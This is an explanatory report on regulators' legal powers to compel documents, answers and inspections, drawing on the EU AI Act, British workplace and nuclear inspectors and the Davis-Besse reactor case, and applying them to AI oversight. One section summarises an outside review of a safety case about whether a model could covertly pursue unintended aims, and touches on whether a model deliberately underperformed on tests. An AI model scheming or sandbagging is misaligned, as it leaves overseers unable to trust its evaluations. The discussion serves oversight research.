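# Regulators' Legal Powers to Demand Documents and Testimony, and What They Offer AI Oversight

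## What it means to compel a company to hand over evidence

An information power is a statutory power that lets a public authority require a person to supply documents, answers or access, with a penalty for refusal. Workplace inspectors, nuclear and financial regulators and competition authorities all hold such powers, and many use them in routine supervision as well as against suspected wrongdoers. AI developers came under a comparable regime only recently. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude), and it has had enforceable powers to demand information from them since 2 August 2026.

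The case for such powers starts from the fact that a developer holds the evidence for its own safety claims, including test results, logs, analyses and internal records. Everyone else sees only what the developer chooses to show, unless a law gives them a right to more.

### The argument and the records beneath it

Some AI developers now set out their claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain formally introduced the format for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers in safety-critical industries keep a safety case up to date from first design to decommissioning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the format to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and divides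 a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reader should presume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them. The paper's examples of evidence include an evaluation report with its method and test script, a report by outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults), and the names of the experts who helped to set the danger thresholds. A developer can summarise all this in a few pages, but a reader who has only the summary must take the rest on trust.

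*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an adequate grasp of its own situation. It then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on the company's tests. The reviewers spent about four person-months on the review. Their only contact with the company was a clarification of the main claim at the start and an invitation to comment on a draft near the end.

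The reviewers lacked much of the information they needed. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also did not know whether the company had used the safety case at all when it decided to deploy the model. Google DeepMind had not published the hazard and risk records that normally underlie a safety case, if they existed. So the reviewers themselves traced possible routes to harm, estimated how critical the system was and defined "severe harm". In a closer exchange, they observe, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analysis before going further, but they had no power to require the company to provide it.

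Barrett and colleagues praise the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument, so it would be unfair to accuse it of concealment. They also worry that criticism like theirs could discourage developers from sharing safety cases in future. That worry is a reason to want legal powers, since developers who share evidence voluntarily may stop once readers turn critical. Barrett and colleagues propose a milder remedy, that developers should disclose that restricted evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. Business customers are in a similar position, as frontier developers do not currently give them safety cases for the models they build on, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

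Compulsion would change who decides what the outsider sees, but it would not solve other problems. If nobody at a company ever wrote a hazard analysis, demanding one would reveal only that it doesn't exist, though that is useful to know. Records may not settle the scientific dispute either. The reviewers judged that the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it would lack it in deployment. Full transcripts might help with one of their doubts, whether the model had deliberately underperformed, because a score alone doesn't show whether a model was unable to do a task or didn't try. Transcripts would be much less useful for showing that the test tasks resemble real use.

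### Eight powers, from mildest to most intrusive

The mildest power is a duty to report, under which a firm must tell the regulator about certain events without being asked. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The weakness of a reporting duty is that the firm is the first to judge what counts as an incident.

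Companies can decline to answer some written requests from regulators. Under Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on competition procedure, the Commission can send a company a "simple request" for information. The company does not have to answer, but it risks a fine if it answers misleadingly. A production notice, by contrast, is compulsory. Under Part XI of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or its Prudential Regulation Authority can send a firm a written notice requiring it to hand over specified documents within a reasonable period.

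Documents contain only what somebody wrote down, and a firm that expects demands may write down less. Regulators can seek the rest through compelled interviews, where a person who refuses to answer without a lawful excuse commits an offence or contempt. In *Conduct of typical enforcement investigations* (2025), the FCA warns that a court can treat someone who fails to attend such an interview as if they were in contempt and impose a fine, imprisonment or both.

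A regulator that lacks the people or expertise to interpret the evidence it would receive can order an expert review at the firm's expense, which also produces new analysis. The FCA used this power 31 times in 2025/26, and the reviews completed that year cost firms an average of £2.5m per review, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*.

Powers of entry and inspection let a regulator look for evidence on a company's premises. Under section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a British inspector may enter premises at any reasonable time, or at any time if the situation may be dangerous, and may take photographs and samples and have suspect articles dismantled or tested. This is a considerable advantage over a written demand, because the inspector can look around without already knowing roughly what to ask for.

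A regulator can also station inspectors at a site permanently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps two resident inspectors at each operating American nuclear plant, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, requires plants to give NRC inspectors a rent-free office and the same access as regular employees, and to ensure that staff do not announce an inspector's arrival.

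The last power is search under warrant. Section 176 of the Financial Services and Markets Act allows a magistrate to authorise the police to enter premises and seize documents that a firm has failed to produce, or would probably destroy if a regulator asked for them.

This ranking of the eight powers is approximate. A site visit that lasts an afternoon may disrupt a firm less than months of work by an outside expert. A search is the harshest of them, but it is poorly suited to learning how a firm tests its products, which takes time. An inspector based at the firm is better placed to do that. The ranking leaves out the evaluators whom some AI companies now admit, because those companies let them in voluntarily.

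### Five questions about any power

Two regulators may both hold a power called a production notice and yet have very different chances of getting the document. Five questions bring out the difference:

1. Who can the regulator make answer?
2. What can the regulator demand?
3. What triggers the power?
4. What may the firm withhold?
5. What does refusal cost?

Evidence often lies outside the firm under scrutiny, with a contractor, a sister company or a former employee, so it matters whom a regulator can compel to answer. British financial regulators can send a notice to other companies in a firm's group and to firms that have since given up their authorisation. Under section 175 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can also require a third person to produce a document that person holds. By contrast, the European Commission's power to request information under Article 91 of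 the EU AI Act applies to the provider of the model, who may answer through a representative or a lawyer.

The main distinction is between demands for documents and demands for information. A demand for documents covers what already exists, while a demand for information can oblige the firm to compile an answer that nobody had yet written. Section 175 also lets the regulator require the firm, or its present and former directors, auditors and employees, to explain a document. With several thousand pages of AI test logs, the explanation may well be more useful than the logs. If a firm fails to produce a document, the regulator can also make it state, to the best of its knowledge, where the document is.

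Some powers require the regulator to suspect a breach, while others require only that the request relate to its ordinary work. British financial regulators, for example, may demand whatever they reasonably require for their functions, and the Commission may ask an AI developer for information necessary to assess its compliance. The looser requirement is much better for safety purposes, because a regulator that must first show grounds for suspicion may need the requested documents to find those grounds. The looser requirement still has limits. According to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners, companies have occasionally defeated overbroad requests from the Commission in competition cases, where a request must not be "excessively succinct, vague or generic".

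Penalties for refusal can fall on a person or on the company. An individual can be imprisoned for contempt, and a large company cannot serve that sentence for them. Companies are usually fined. In EU competition cases, the fine for an incorrect answer can reach 1% of worldwide turnover, as Chambers notes. Under Regulation 1/2003 on EUR-Lex (2009), the Commission can also impose a periodic penalty that grows until the company supplies complete and correct information. A rich company might decide to pay a single fine rather than answer, but with a periodic penalty it owes more the longer it withholds the information.

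### What a firm may hold back

Legal professional privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers, and some documents made for litigation. Most information powers do not override it. Section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act does not compel anyone to produce a document that they could withhold from a court because of privilege. According to Mondaq's *The regulatory arsenal of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority*, the FCA cannot demand "protected items", which are broadly the documents that privilege covers. Privilege generally protects confidential legal advice about what a failed test means for a company's liability, but a regulator may still be able to demand the test log, because an ordinary log is not a communication with a lawyer.

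The privilege against self-incrimination is a person's right not to give answers that would help convict them. One way lawmakers still get such answers is by keeping the right narrow. In EU competition cases, a company may refuse a question only if the answer might amount to a direct admission that it broke the rules, and it must still hand over documents that could prove the same thing.

The other is use immunity, a rule that a compelled answer cannot be used as evidence against the person who gave it. Under section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, an inspector can make a person answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true, but no court may then admit those answers against that person or their spouse or civil partner. If an engineer described a skipped test under a rule like this, the answer could not be used against the engineer, but the wording of the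 immunity would not keep it out of a case against the engineer's employer.

A company usually may not refuse to show a regulator its trade secrets. It is protected instead by a duty of confidentiality, which limits what the regulator may do with the information after receiving it. EU competition officials, for instance, may use information only for the purpose for which they collected it, and must not disclose material covered by professional secrecy. Article 78 of the AI Act places a similar duty on the authorities that apply the Act and expressly extends it to source code. That extension would have little point if developers could refuse to hand over their source code.

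A developer's fear of a leak is not, on its own, a legal ground for refusing to answer the Commission. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets detailed rules for evaluating AI models, the Commission may demand access to source code and model weights, the numerical values that a model acquires in training. Outside experts who work for the Commission must commit to keeping what they see confidential. If a company identifies part of a document as a business secret, the Commission keeps the document but restricts who else may read it. These protections cannot rule out hacking, so a developer may fairly object to a regulator with poor computer security. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before the appointment.

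This rule has exceptions. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the German Federal Supreme Court held in 2024 that disclosure of trade secrets in a competition investigation must be suitable, necessary and appropriate, and weighed the needs of the investigation against commercial confidentiality. British law gives banks a qualified right to withhold information they hold in confidence for customers. Under section 175, that right lapses if the customer consents, if the bank or the customer is under investigation, or if the investigating authority specifically authorises the demand.

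## British health and safety inspectors and nuclear inspectors

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates safety at work and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates licensed nuclear sites. Inspectors from both bodies can enter a site, question the people there and demand documents, under statutes with very similar wording. Nuclear operators also need ONR's permission for certain steps, such as restarting a reactor, and must give ONR the evidence to support their request.

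### Entering and examining a workplace

HSE inspectors carry a "warrant", which is their written appointment rather than a court order. HSE's *Warranted powers of HSE inspectors* (2022) lists the powers that come with it. Under section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector may enter any premises they have reason to believe they need to enter to enforce health and safety law. They do not have to suspect an offence or apply to a judge, whereas American law restricts many inspections without a judicial warrant. HSE usually arranges visits in advance, according to the consultancy Assurity Consulting, but its inspectors can also arrive unannounced.

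An inspector who reasonably expects serious obstruction may bring a police officer. An inspector may also bring equipment and anyone else HSE has authorised, including people with specialist knowledge the inspector lacks.

Once inside, the inspector can order people to leave the premises, or anything in them, undisturbed for as long as an examination reasonably requires. HSE's enforcement guide, *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers*, recommends a written notice with a fixed period if the inspector doubts the employer will comply. HSE also warns inspectors not to rely on a report the employer plans to commission, because the employer may be able to withhold it by claiming legal privilege. The safer course is to preserve the machine and have HSE's own expert examine it. A similar order could be valuable after an AI incident, since a developer might otherwise alter or delete the version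 of the model involved.

Inspectors need more justification to dismantle, test or remove an article than to photograph or sample it. The article must appear to have caused danger to health or safety, or to be likely to. Inspectors must consult suitable people about the dangers of a test before carrying it out, and must normally let a responsible person from the premises watch if that person asks.

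HSE adds its own safeguards. Inspectors should divide a sample into three parts, give one to the occupier, send one for analysis and keep the last. They should leave enough of a tested item for someone else to repeat the test, as far as possible. If they can't, they should film or otherwise record what they did. A company that disputes the result can then check it, which is harder to arrange when a regulator relies on the company's own testing.

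### Documents, computers and compelled answers

Section 20(2)(k) covers documents that health and safety law requires a business to keep, and any others that the inspector needs to see for an examination or investigation. HSE takes the second category to include any document that helps an inspector decide whether to prosecute. Inspectors can read and copy these documents but have no right under this power to seize the originals. If there is no copier on site, an inspector may take an original away to copy it, leaving a notice that identifies the document and includes a promise to return it.

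Section 20 does not mention computers, so HSE's guide relies mainly on section 20(2)(m), which gives inspectors "any other power which is necessary" to enforce the law. In a straightforward case, the inspector asks the business to print out the information and asks whether the computer is working properly. If the business is uncooperative, or the inspector needs to prove that somebody falsely dated an entry, the inspector may bring a computer expert to examine the machine and extract what is needed. In an exceptional case, where the inspector knows a computer holds a large amount of relevant material, they may consider having the expert copy the entire hard drive and take the copy away. HSE reasons that this deprives the business of its computer for the shortest possible time.

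The guide assumes that the evidence is on a machine in the building. An AI developer's test logs are more likely to be on remote servers, and a copied laptop might contain few of them. Section 20(2)(l) would then matter more. It lets an inspector require any person to provide the facilities and assistance the inspector needs, for matters within that person's control or responsibility. An inspector could presumably use it to make an engineer with access to the logs retrieve them. Section 20 has one express exception for electronic records. Since 2020, inspectors have not been able to use the section to obtain communications data from a telecommunications or postal operator without the operator's consent.

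Under section 20(2)(j), an inspector can compel signed answers from anyone the inspector reasonably believes can give relevant information, which could include a contractor or a former employee. The person questioned may choose one companion, and nobody else may attend unless the inspector agrees, so an employer has no right to have a manager present. HSE relies on a 2003 High Court case for its view that inspectors can also ask questions in writing.

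Inspectors can also use interviews to check documents. If an employer produces a document to show what it did about safety, HSE recommends taking it to the workers who should have known about those steps or benefited from them. The inspector asks whether they had heard of the document and whether anyone took the steps. The same method would suit an AI developer's written test protocol, since the staff who ran the test can say whether they followed it.

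Legal privilege and use immunity limit these powers. An incident report may be privileged if the company commissioned it mainly for litigation, but not if it did so simply because an incident had occurred. Inspectors also have no general power of search and seizure. If a firm says a document doesn't exist and an inspector doubts it, the inspector can question people about it. The inspector needs written consent to search the premises for it, and must first explain that the firm can refuse. HSE expects such searches to be very rare and tells inspectors to take legal advice beforehand.

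Inspectors must also use the powers only when it is necessary, justified and proportionate, because human rights law binds HSE. If an inspector exceeds the powers, a court may exclude the evidence and the company may sue for damages. These risks give inspectors a reason to ask for what they need before ordering anyone to supply it, and the guide reminds them that they may get the evidence voluntarily.

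### Written notices, confidentiality and penalties

HSE can also demand information without visiting anyone. Under section 27 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, it may serve a notice on any person requiring information that it needs for its functions, and it may set the form and deadline. It needs the consent of the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, who may give general consent in advance for a class of cases. The regulations that set up a separate Building Safety Regulator removed a subsection of section 27 in January 2026 but left this power in place.

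Section 28 restricts disclosure of the information obtained. A person who obtains information under section 20, expressly including trade secrets, may disclose it only to carry out their functions, for legal proceedings and certain inquiries, or with consent. A similar rule covers answers to section 27 notices, with exceptions for sharing with government departments, other enforcing authorities and the police.

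These restrictions protect companies less than they appear to. Neither applies if the body holding the information is a public authority under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 and is not holding it on someone else's behalf. In *General principles*, its guidance on disclosure, HSE says it can disclose information it has acquired unless the law prohibits or restricts disclosure or a freedom of information exemption covers the information. Its policy is to disclose when doing so would serve a positive health and safety purpose. A company worried about a trade secret would therefore need to check both those exemptions and section 28. Inspectors must also give employees factual information about their workplace when the employees need it to stay adequately informed about their health and safety, and must give the employer the same information.

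Section 33 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets out the offences, and Schedule 3A to the same Act sets the maximum penalties. The main ones for withholding or misusing information in England and Wales are these:

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Refusing an inspector's requirement under section 20 | Two years' imprisonment, an unlimited fine, or both |
| Preventing someone from answering an inspector's questions | Two years' imprisonment, an unlimited fine, or both |
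| Intentionally obstructing an inspector | 51 weeks' imprisonment, a fine, or both |
| Failing to comply with a section 27 notice | An unlimited fine |
| Knowingly or recklessly making a false statement when supplying required information | Two years' imprisonment, an unlimited fine, or both |
| Disclosing information in breach of section 27 or 28 | Two years' imprisonment, an unlimited fine, or both |

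The maximum prison term for obstruction is 51 weeks, but it is six months for any offence committed before section 281(5) of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 takes effect. Only the lower courts can try obstruction. The Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 allowed the higher courts to try refusals to answer an inspector. Before that, according to the Act's *Explanatory Notes*, only the lower courts could try them.

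Oddly, refusing an inspector can lead to prison, while ignoring a written notice from HSE itself can lead only to a fine. This makes an inspector's demand the stronger tool against a rich and reluctant company, because the inspector can direct it at a particular manager, who would personally risk prison by refusing. A company deciding whether to refuse would also want to know how often HSE prosecutes refusals, which the maximum penalties don't show.

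### The nuclear inspector's powers

Parliament created ONR through the Energy Act 2013, and it became the statutory regulator of nuclear sites in Great Britain in 2014. Schedule 8 to the Act gives ONR's inspectors most of the powers in section 20, including the powers to enter premises, carry out tests, order that things be left undisturbed, and demand documents and signed answers. The schedule also includes the protections for compelled answers and privileged documents. Anyone who refuses an inspector's requirement can be imprisoned for up to two years, as under the 1974 Act.

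Some of the differences reflect the risk of theft or sabotage. A nuclear inspector may enter at any hour if delay might harm nuclear security, and may test or take an article for security reasons even if it poses no danger to health. An inspector needs a magistrate's warrant to enter a private home unless the situation may be dangerous.

The schedule also has more modern provisions on records. A "document" includes information recorded in any form. An inspector may require electronic information in legible form, and may demand access to any computer used in connection with it and check how that computer operates. HSE must rely on its inspectors' residual power for most of this and justify it case by case. The express wording is better for evidence that depends on software, such as AI test results, because checking how a log was produced may matter as much as reading it.

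Section 97 of the Energy Act 2013 also lets ONR serve a notice on any person demanding information that it needs for its functions. Unlike section 27 of the 1974 Act, it does not require a minister's consent. The notice can impose a continuing duty. The official commentary on the Energy Act gives the examples of quarterly returns and records of the quantities and locations of nuclear material. A person who refuses commits an offence but faces only a fine. The Energy Act also makes it an offence to intentionally enter false information in a record that nuclear law requires.

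### Records that a licence requires

All these powers depend on somebody having the information. Nuclear law deals with this through the site licence, which an operator must hold before it uses a site to install or operate a reactor. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence, and several oblige the operator to create evidence as well as hand it over.

Under condition 6, reproduced in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), the operator must make adequate records to show that it complies with its licence. It must normally keep them for 30 years and give ONR copies of any that ONR specifies. Condition 14 requires arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases at every phase from design to decommissioning, and ONR can again specify the documents it wants. Condition 15 requires the operator to review its safety cases periodically and lets ONR direct it to carry out a further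 reassessment and report the results, so ONR can ask for new analysis as well as existing documents.

Condition 13 requires each operator to set up a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one independent of its operations, and to refer specified safety matters to it. ONR can reject a member. Within 14 days of each meeting, the operator must send ONR a full and accurate record of the discussion, including any advice the committee gave. ONR can also call for the documents the committee considered. If the operator intends to reject any of the committee's advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons.

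A regulator that relies on production notices must first suspect that an argument took place and then work out which document might record it. Condition 13 instead requires the licensee to tell ONR, without being asked, when it overrules its safety committee. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to send a regulator the minutes of the group that reviews a model before release, and to report any decision to release the model against that group's advice. A likely drawback is that committee members who know a regulator will read the minutes may speak less freely, or settle their differences before the meeting. ONR's power to question people individually partly remedies this.

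### Why an operator that needs consent has a reason to supply evidence

ONR has six "primary powers" under the licence conditions: specification, approval, consent, direction, agreement and notification. It can use them to create hold points, which are stages that the operator may not pass without ONR's formal written consent. Hold points can apply when an operator commissions a new plant, modifies an existing one, or moves from one stage of decommissioning to the next.

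Restarting a reactor is an example. According to older ONR guidance, the maintenance schedules of Britain's power reactors have required a shutdown at least every three years so that staff can inspect, maintain and test equipment they cannot reach while the reactor runs. Under condition 30(3), ONR may bar the operator from restarting the plant without consent. Suppose engineers find unexpected wear in a component during the shutdown, and the operator believes the reactor can run safely for another three years.

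The operator now has to persuade ONR. If the inspection results are incomplete, ONR can ask for the rest and withhold consent while it waits. The operator can't sell electricity from the reactor in the meantime, so it loses more money the longer it takes to respond. Managers who might have spent months contesting a production notice therefore have a reason to find the measurements quickly, make the engineers available to explain them, and pay for further analysis if ONR is still unconvinced.

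If ONR could only demand information by notice, it would have to work out what to ask for and send the notice. If the operator refused, ONR would have to prosecute and prove the offence, and the reactor could keep running in the meantime unless ONR used some other power to stop it. Even if the court then fined the operator, ONR might still not have the measurements, whereas an operator cannot get past a hold point by paying a fine.

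The answers are also likely to differ in quality. A firm can comply with a production notice by handing over exactly what the notice describes, even if the documents are confusing or omit something important that ONR did not know to request. An operator seeking consent gains little from a technically complete but unconvincing answer, so it has a reason to explain its answer and fill any gaps it notices.

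Prohibition notices and hold points differ in who bears the burden when the evidence is uncertain. An ONR inspector can stop a dangerous activity with a prohibition notice, which may take effect immediately, but must first form the opinion that the activity involves a risk of serious personal injury, and must state the reasons for that opinion. If the operator holds the evidence of that risk, the inspector may be unable to reach that opinion. At a hold point, a lack of evidence counts against the operator, because the activity cannot proceed until ONR consents.

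Operators face this burden from the start of a project. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) requires an adequate report showing that the site is suitable before ONR grants a licence. A further safety report must justify starting construction that matters for nuclear safety, which typically begins with pouring the first structural concrete. An operator that later wants to run a plant for longer between shutdowns must ask for ONR's agreement and provide an adequate safety justification.

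However, an operator seeking consent wants to persuade ONR, so it has good reason to emphasise favourable tests and say little about doubts that its own engineers raised. ONR therefore still needs the committee minutes, the record-keeping duties and the power to question staff to help it discover what the operator left out.

Withholding consent can also put pressure on the regulator. An idle reactor is expensive for the public as well as its owner, and the government's growth duty requires ONR to consider economic growth. A regulator under pressure may accept weaker evidence than it would like. The threat of withholding consent also works only if the activity needs permission. An AI developer that can release a model without permission loses no sales if it fails to convince a regulator.

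### Proposals to speed up nuclear licensing

The British system may soon change. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government-commissioned review, published wide-ranging recommendations in November 2025. In its April 2026 licensing guide, ONR warned that the government's response might significantly change the regulation of new nuclear programmes. ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, wrote in the guide that ONR could become more efficient in areas the Taskforce had identified. A partnership between Britain and the United States also aims to speed up site licensing. ONR said it would revise its licensing process as these initiatives took effect.

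ONR could license reactors faster without accepting weaker evidence. It already adapts its licensing route according to whether regulators in other countries have assessed a reactor design, and it could save a good deal of time by not repeating their work, provided it can see the evidence they relied on. Removing hold points would also save time, but the operator would then have less reason to volunteer evidence, and ONR would have to demand more of it.

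## The US nuclear regulator and the Davis-Besse reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates American nuclear operators, and its powers to demand information are roughly as wide as those of Britain's ONR. In 2001 the NRC sent written questions to FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, about possible cracks in the plant's reactor. After months of correspondence, the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. The following month, workers discovered that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid.

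### What the NRC can demand

Section 161(c) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now part of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, lets the NRC subpoena any person to testify, produce documents, or both. The person doesn't have to hold a licence, so the NRC can subpoena a component manufacturer, a consultant or a retired engineer. The NRC can't punish a refusal itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Contempt proceedings* (2016), the Attorney General must first ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can then punish anyone who disobeys its order.

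The NRC has a more direct method for its own licensees. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(f), requires reactor operators, as a condition of their licence, to answer questions in writing and under oath or affirmation when the answers would help the NRC decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The NRC must prepare reasons showing that the potential safety significance justifies the burden on the operator, unless it is only checking compliance with existing requirements. The main purpose of the oath, according to the NRC's *Requirements for Oath or Affirmation*, is to make the signer more aware of the legal obligation to tell the truth. The oath also means that a particular person has vouched for the answer.

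Another NRC regulation, *Completeness and accuracy of information* (10 CFR 50.9, 1987), applies whether or not an answer is sworn. Everything an operator tells the NRC must be complete and accurate in all material respects, as must the records the law requires it to keep, so an operator can break the rule by leaving something out. It must also notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information that has a significant implication for public health and safety. This second duty applies only once the operator has recognised the significance, so an operator whose engineers never ask what a patch of rust means has no duty to report it under this provision.

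Inspectors can check what the operator writes against its records and premises, which 10 CFR 50.70 allows them to examine. The same regulation gives resident inspectors an office and free access to the plant. The NRC requires the office to have visual and acoustic privacy, presumably so that a worker can talk to an inspector without a manager watching or listening.

Companies can't withhold trade secrets from the NRC, or from most other regulators. The regulation 10 CFR 2.390 (eCFR, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*) covers what the NRC may publish. A company that wants a document kept from the public must mark the confidential pages and supply an affidavit from a senior manager describing the specific harm that disclosure would cause. If the NRC agrees that the information is confidential, it weighs the harm to the company's competitive position against the public's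 right to know the basis for a regulatory decision, and it may still publish a trade secret. An AI developer subject to a similar rule could not be sure of keeping a test method confidential once a regulator had relied on it to approve a model.

The NRC can enforce its rules with fines and with orders that change, suspend or revoke a licence. In 2004 the maximum fine was $120,000 per violation per day, according to *Nuclear Regulation*, a report that year by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office). Stopping a reactor cost far more. During a routine 42-day shutdown in 2000, FirstEnergy spent about $23 million on replacement electricity, or roughly $550,000 a day. The NRC had used its strongest power, an order to shut down an operating plant, only once in 28 years. That order went to Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, after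 the NRC discovered control-room staff asleep on duty in 1987.

### The 2001 bulletin and FirstEnergy's replies

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor. Its fuel sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure, and the water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The vessel's lid, or head, is 18 feet across and 6 inches (15 cm) thick. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through it to carry the equipment that raises and lowers the control rods. The nozzles are made of an alloy that can crack, and a crack around a nozzle could eventually break it off and let the cooling water escape.

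In the spring of 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks of this kind. The NRC responded in August with a bulletin, a set of written questions that it can send to many operators at once. Operators must answer a bulletin, but it does not oblige them to repair or inspect anything. This one gave the operators of the most vulnerable reactors 30 days to either send plans for inspecting their nozzles by 31 December or explain why waiting would be safe. Davis-Besse was one of two highly susceptible reactors without a plan that met the December date.

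A thorough inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy already planned one at the end of March 2002 to replace fuel. In September 2001 it proposed to inspect the nozzles during that shutdown, and contended that the reactor would meet the safety requirements until then. The NRC's staff relied on what FirstEnergy told them about earlier leaks and its work to repair them and clean the head. They understood that workers had tried to remove the boric acid during previous shutdowns.

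In fact, a thick layer remained. After the refuelling shutdown in 2000, FirstEnergy's work orders and later reports indicated that workers had cleaned the head, but they had not finished. A regulator that checks a company's answers by demanding the records behind them can therefore still be misled, as the work orders would have supported the false impression. Photographs from the same shutdown showed rust-coloured boric acid on the head and would have been much better evidence, but the NRC would have had to know to ask for them.

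The NRC had reasons to doubt that the reactor was sound. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and FirstEnergy had not recently looked at all of its own nozzles. One of its managers agreed that cracks and leakage were likely. The reactor's operating rules prohibited any leak through the vessel, but the NRC believed it needed more direct proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown on that basis. GAO called this a Catch-22, because the NRC could get the proof only by shutting the reactor down.

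NRC staff instead drafted an order on the ground that a potentially hazardous condition might exist. At the end of November they told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the agency's commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, to lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit until then, and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling in an accident. The NRC accepted within days.

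One NRC official described the measures as "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would do little to slow a crack in seven weeks. Staff valued the assigned operator more, but later learned that FirstEnergy planned to give this person other duties. Unlike a British company at a hold point, FirstEnergy could keep its reactor running unless the NRC stopped it.

In its comments on a draft of GAO's report, the NRC (2004) wrote that nobody had raised a legal objection to the shutdown order and that a weak legal basis was not its reason for holding back. If that is right, the NRC did not need a stronger power to have the reactor head inspected by the end of 2001, and it chose to wait.

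### How the answers entered the NRC's calculations

The NRC used a risk estimate to help decide whether to accept the delay. It put the chance of a cracked nozzle causing a serious loss of cooling water at about 1 in 50 per year. FirstEnergy estimated that such an accident would have about a 1 in 370 chance of damaging the reactor core. Multiplying the two figures gives an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year, which the NRC scaled down to about 1 in 200,000 for the seven-week delay.

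GAO and the NRC later disagreed about which figure to compare with the NRC's guidelines. GAO used the annual figure, which was too high for the NRC normally to approve a change to a plant. The NRC objected that nobody had considered letting the reactor run for another year, so only the lower, seven-week figure mattered. That objection is reasonable, but GAO also pointed to NRC guidance on relaxing a plant's operating rules, which suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million. Even the seven-week figure was ten times higher than that.

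Neither figure included corrosion of the head. The NRC said that any risk assessment assumes complete and accurate information from the operator, and that its staff had thought FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head. According to the NRC, boric acid that leaks onto a clean head does not corrode it, but at Davis-Besse a prolonged leak had combined with old deposits. A misleading account of the cleaning had therefore led the NRC to underestimate the risk.

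GAO's engineering consultants thought the NRC should have anticipated the corrosion anyway, given published tests and experience at French plants. The NRC knew of the French experience, and its staff had concluded in a 1994 internal memo that a leak through a cracked nozzle could corrode the reactor head. The agency did not consider the problem urgent because some analyses indicated that the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous.

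### The cavity in the reactor head

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in mid-February 2002. Workers removed about 900 pounds (400 kg) of boric acid from the head and found three cracked nozzles, much as NRC staff had predicted. On 7 March they discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple. The acid had corroded through the head's carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch (about 8 mm) thick.

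The lining was not designed to hold the pressure in the vessel. It had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. An NRC inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years.

In a preliminary analysis published in May 2004, the NRC estimated that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed, though it warned that the estimate was very uncertain. Running until the end of March, as FirstEnergy originally planned, would have taken up most of the two months in the lower estimate. The seven weeks the NRC allowed exposed the public to extra risk but did not create the cavity. As the NRC pointed out, a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion.

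### What the resident inspectors saw

Two NRC resident inspectors were working at Davis-Besse during the 2000 refuelling shutdown and had plenty of evidence available to them. The plant's air coolers seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but FirstEnergy had to clean boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Boric acid also clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002, and the monitors' filters collected rust particles. The NRC noted these problems in inspection reports in 1999 but called them a "distraction to plant personnel".

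The plant was also losing more water than before. Unexplained leakage had historically been no more than about 0.06 gallons a minute, but it settled between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons after FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999. The inspectors did not pursue the difference because the NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute. The leak that destroyed part of the reactor head came from the nozzle beside the cavity, and FirstEnergy later estimated it at only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of that limit.

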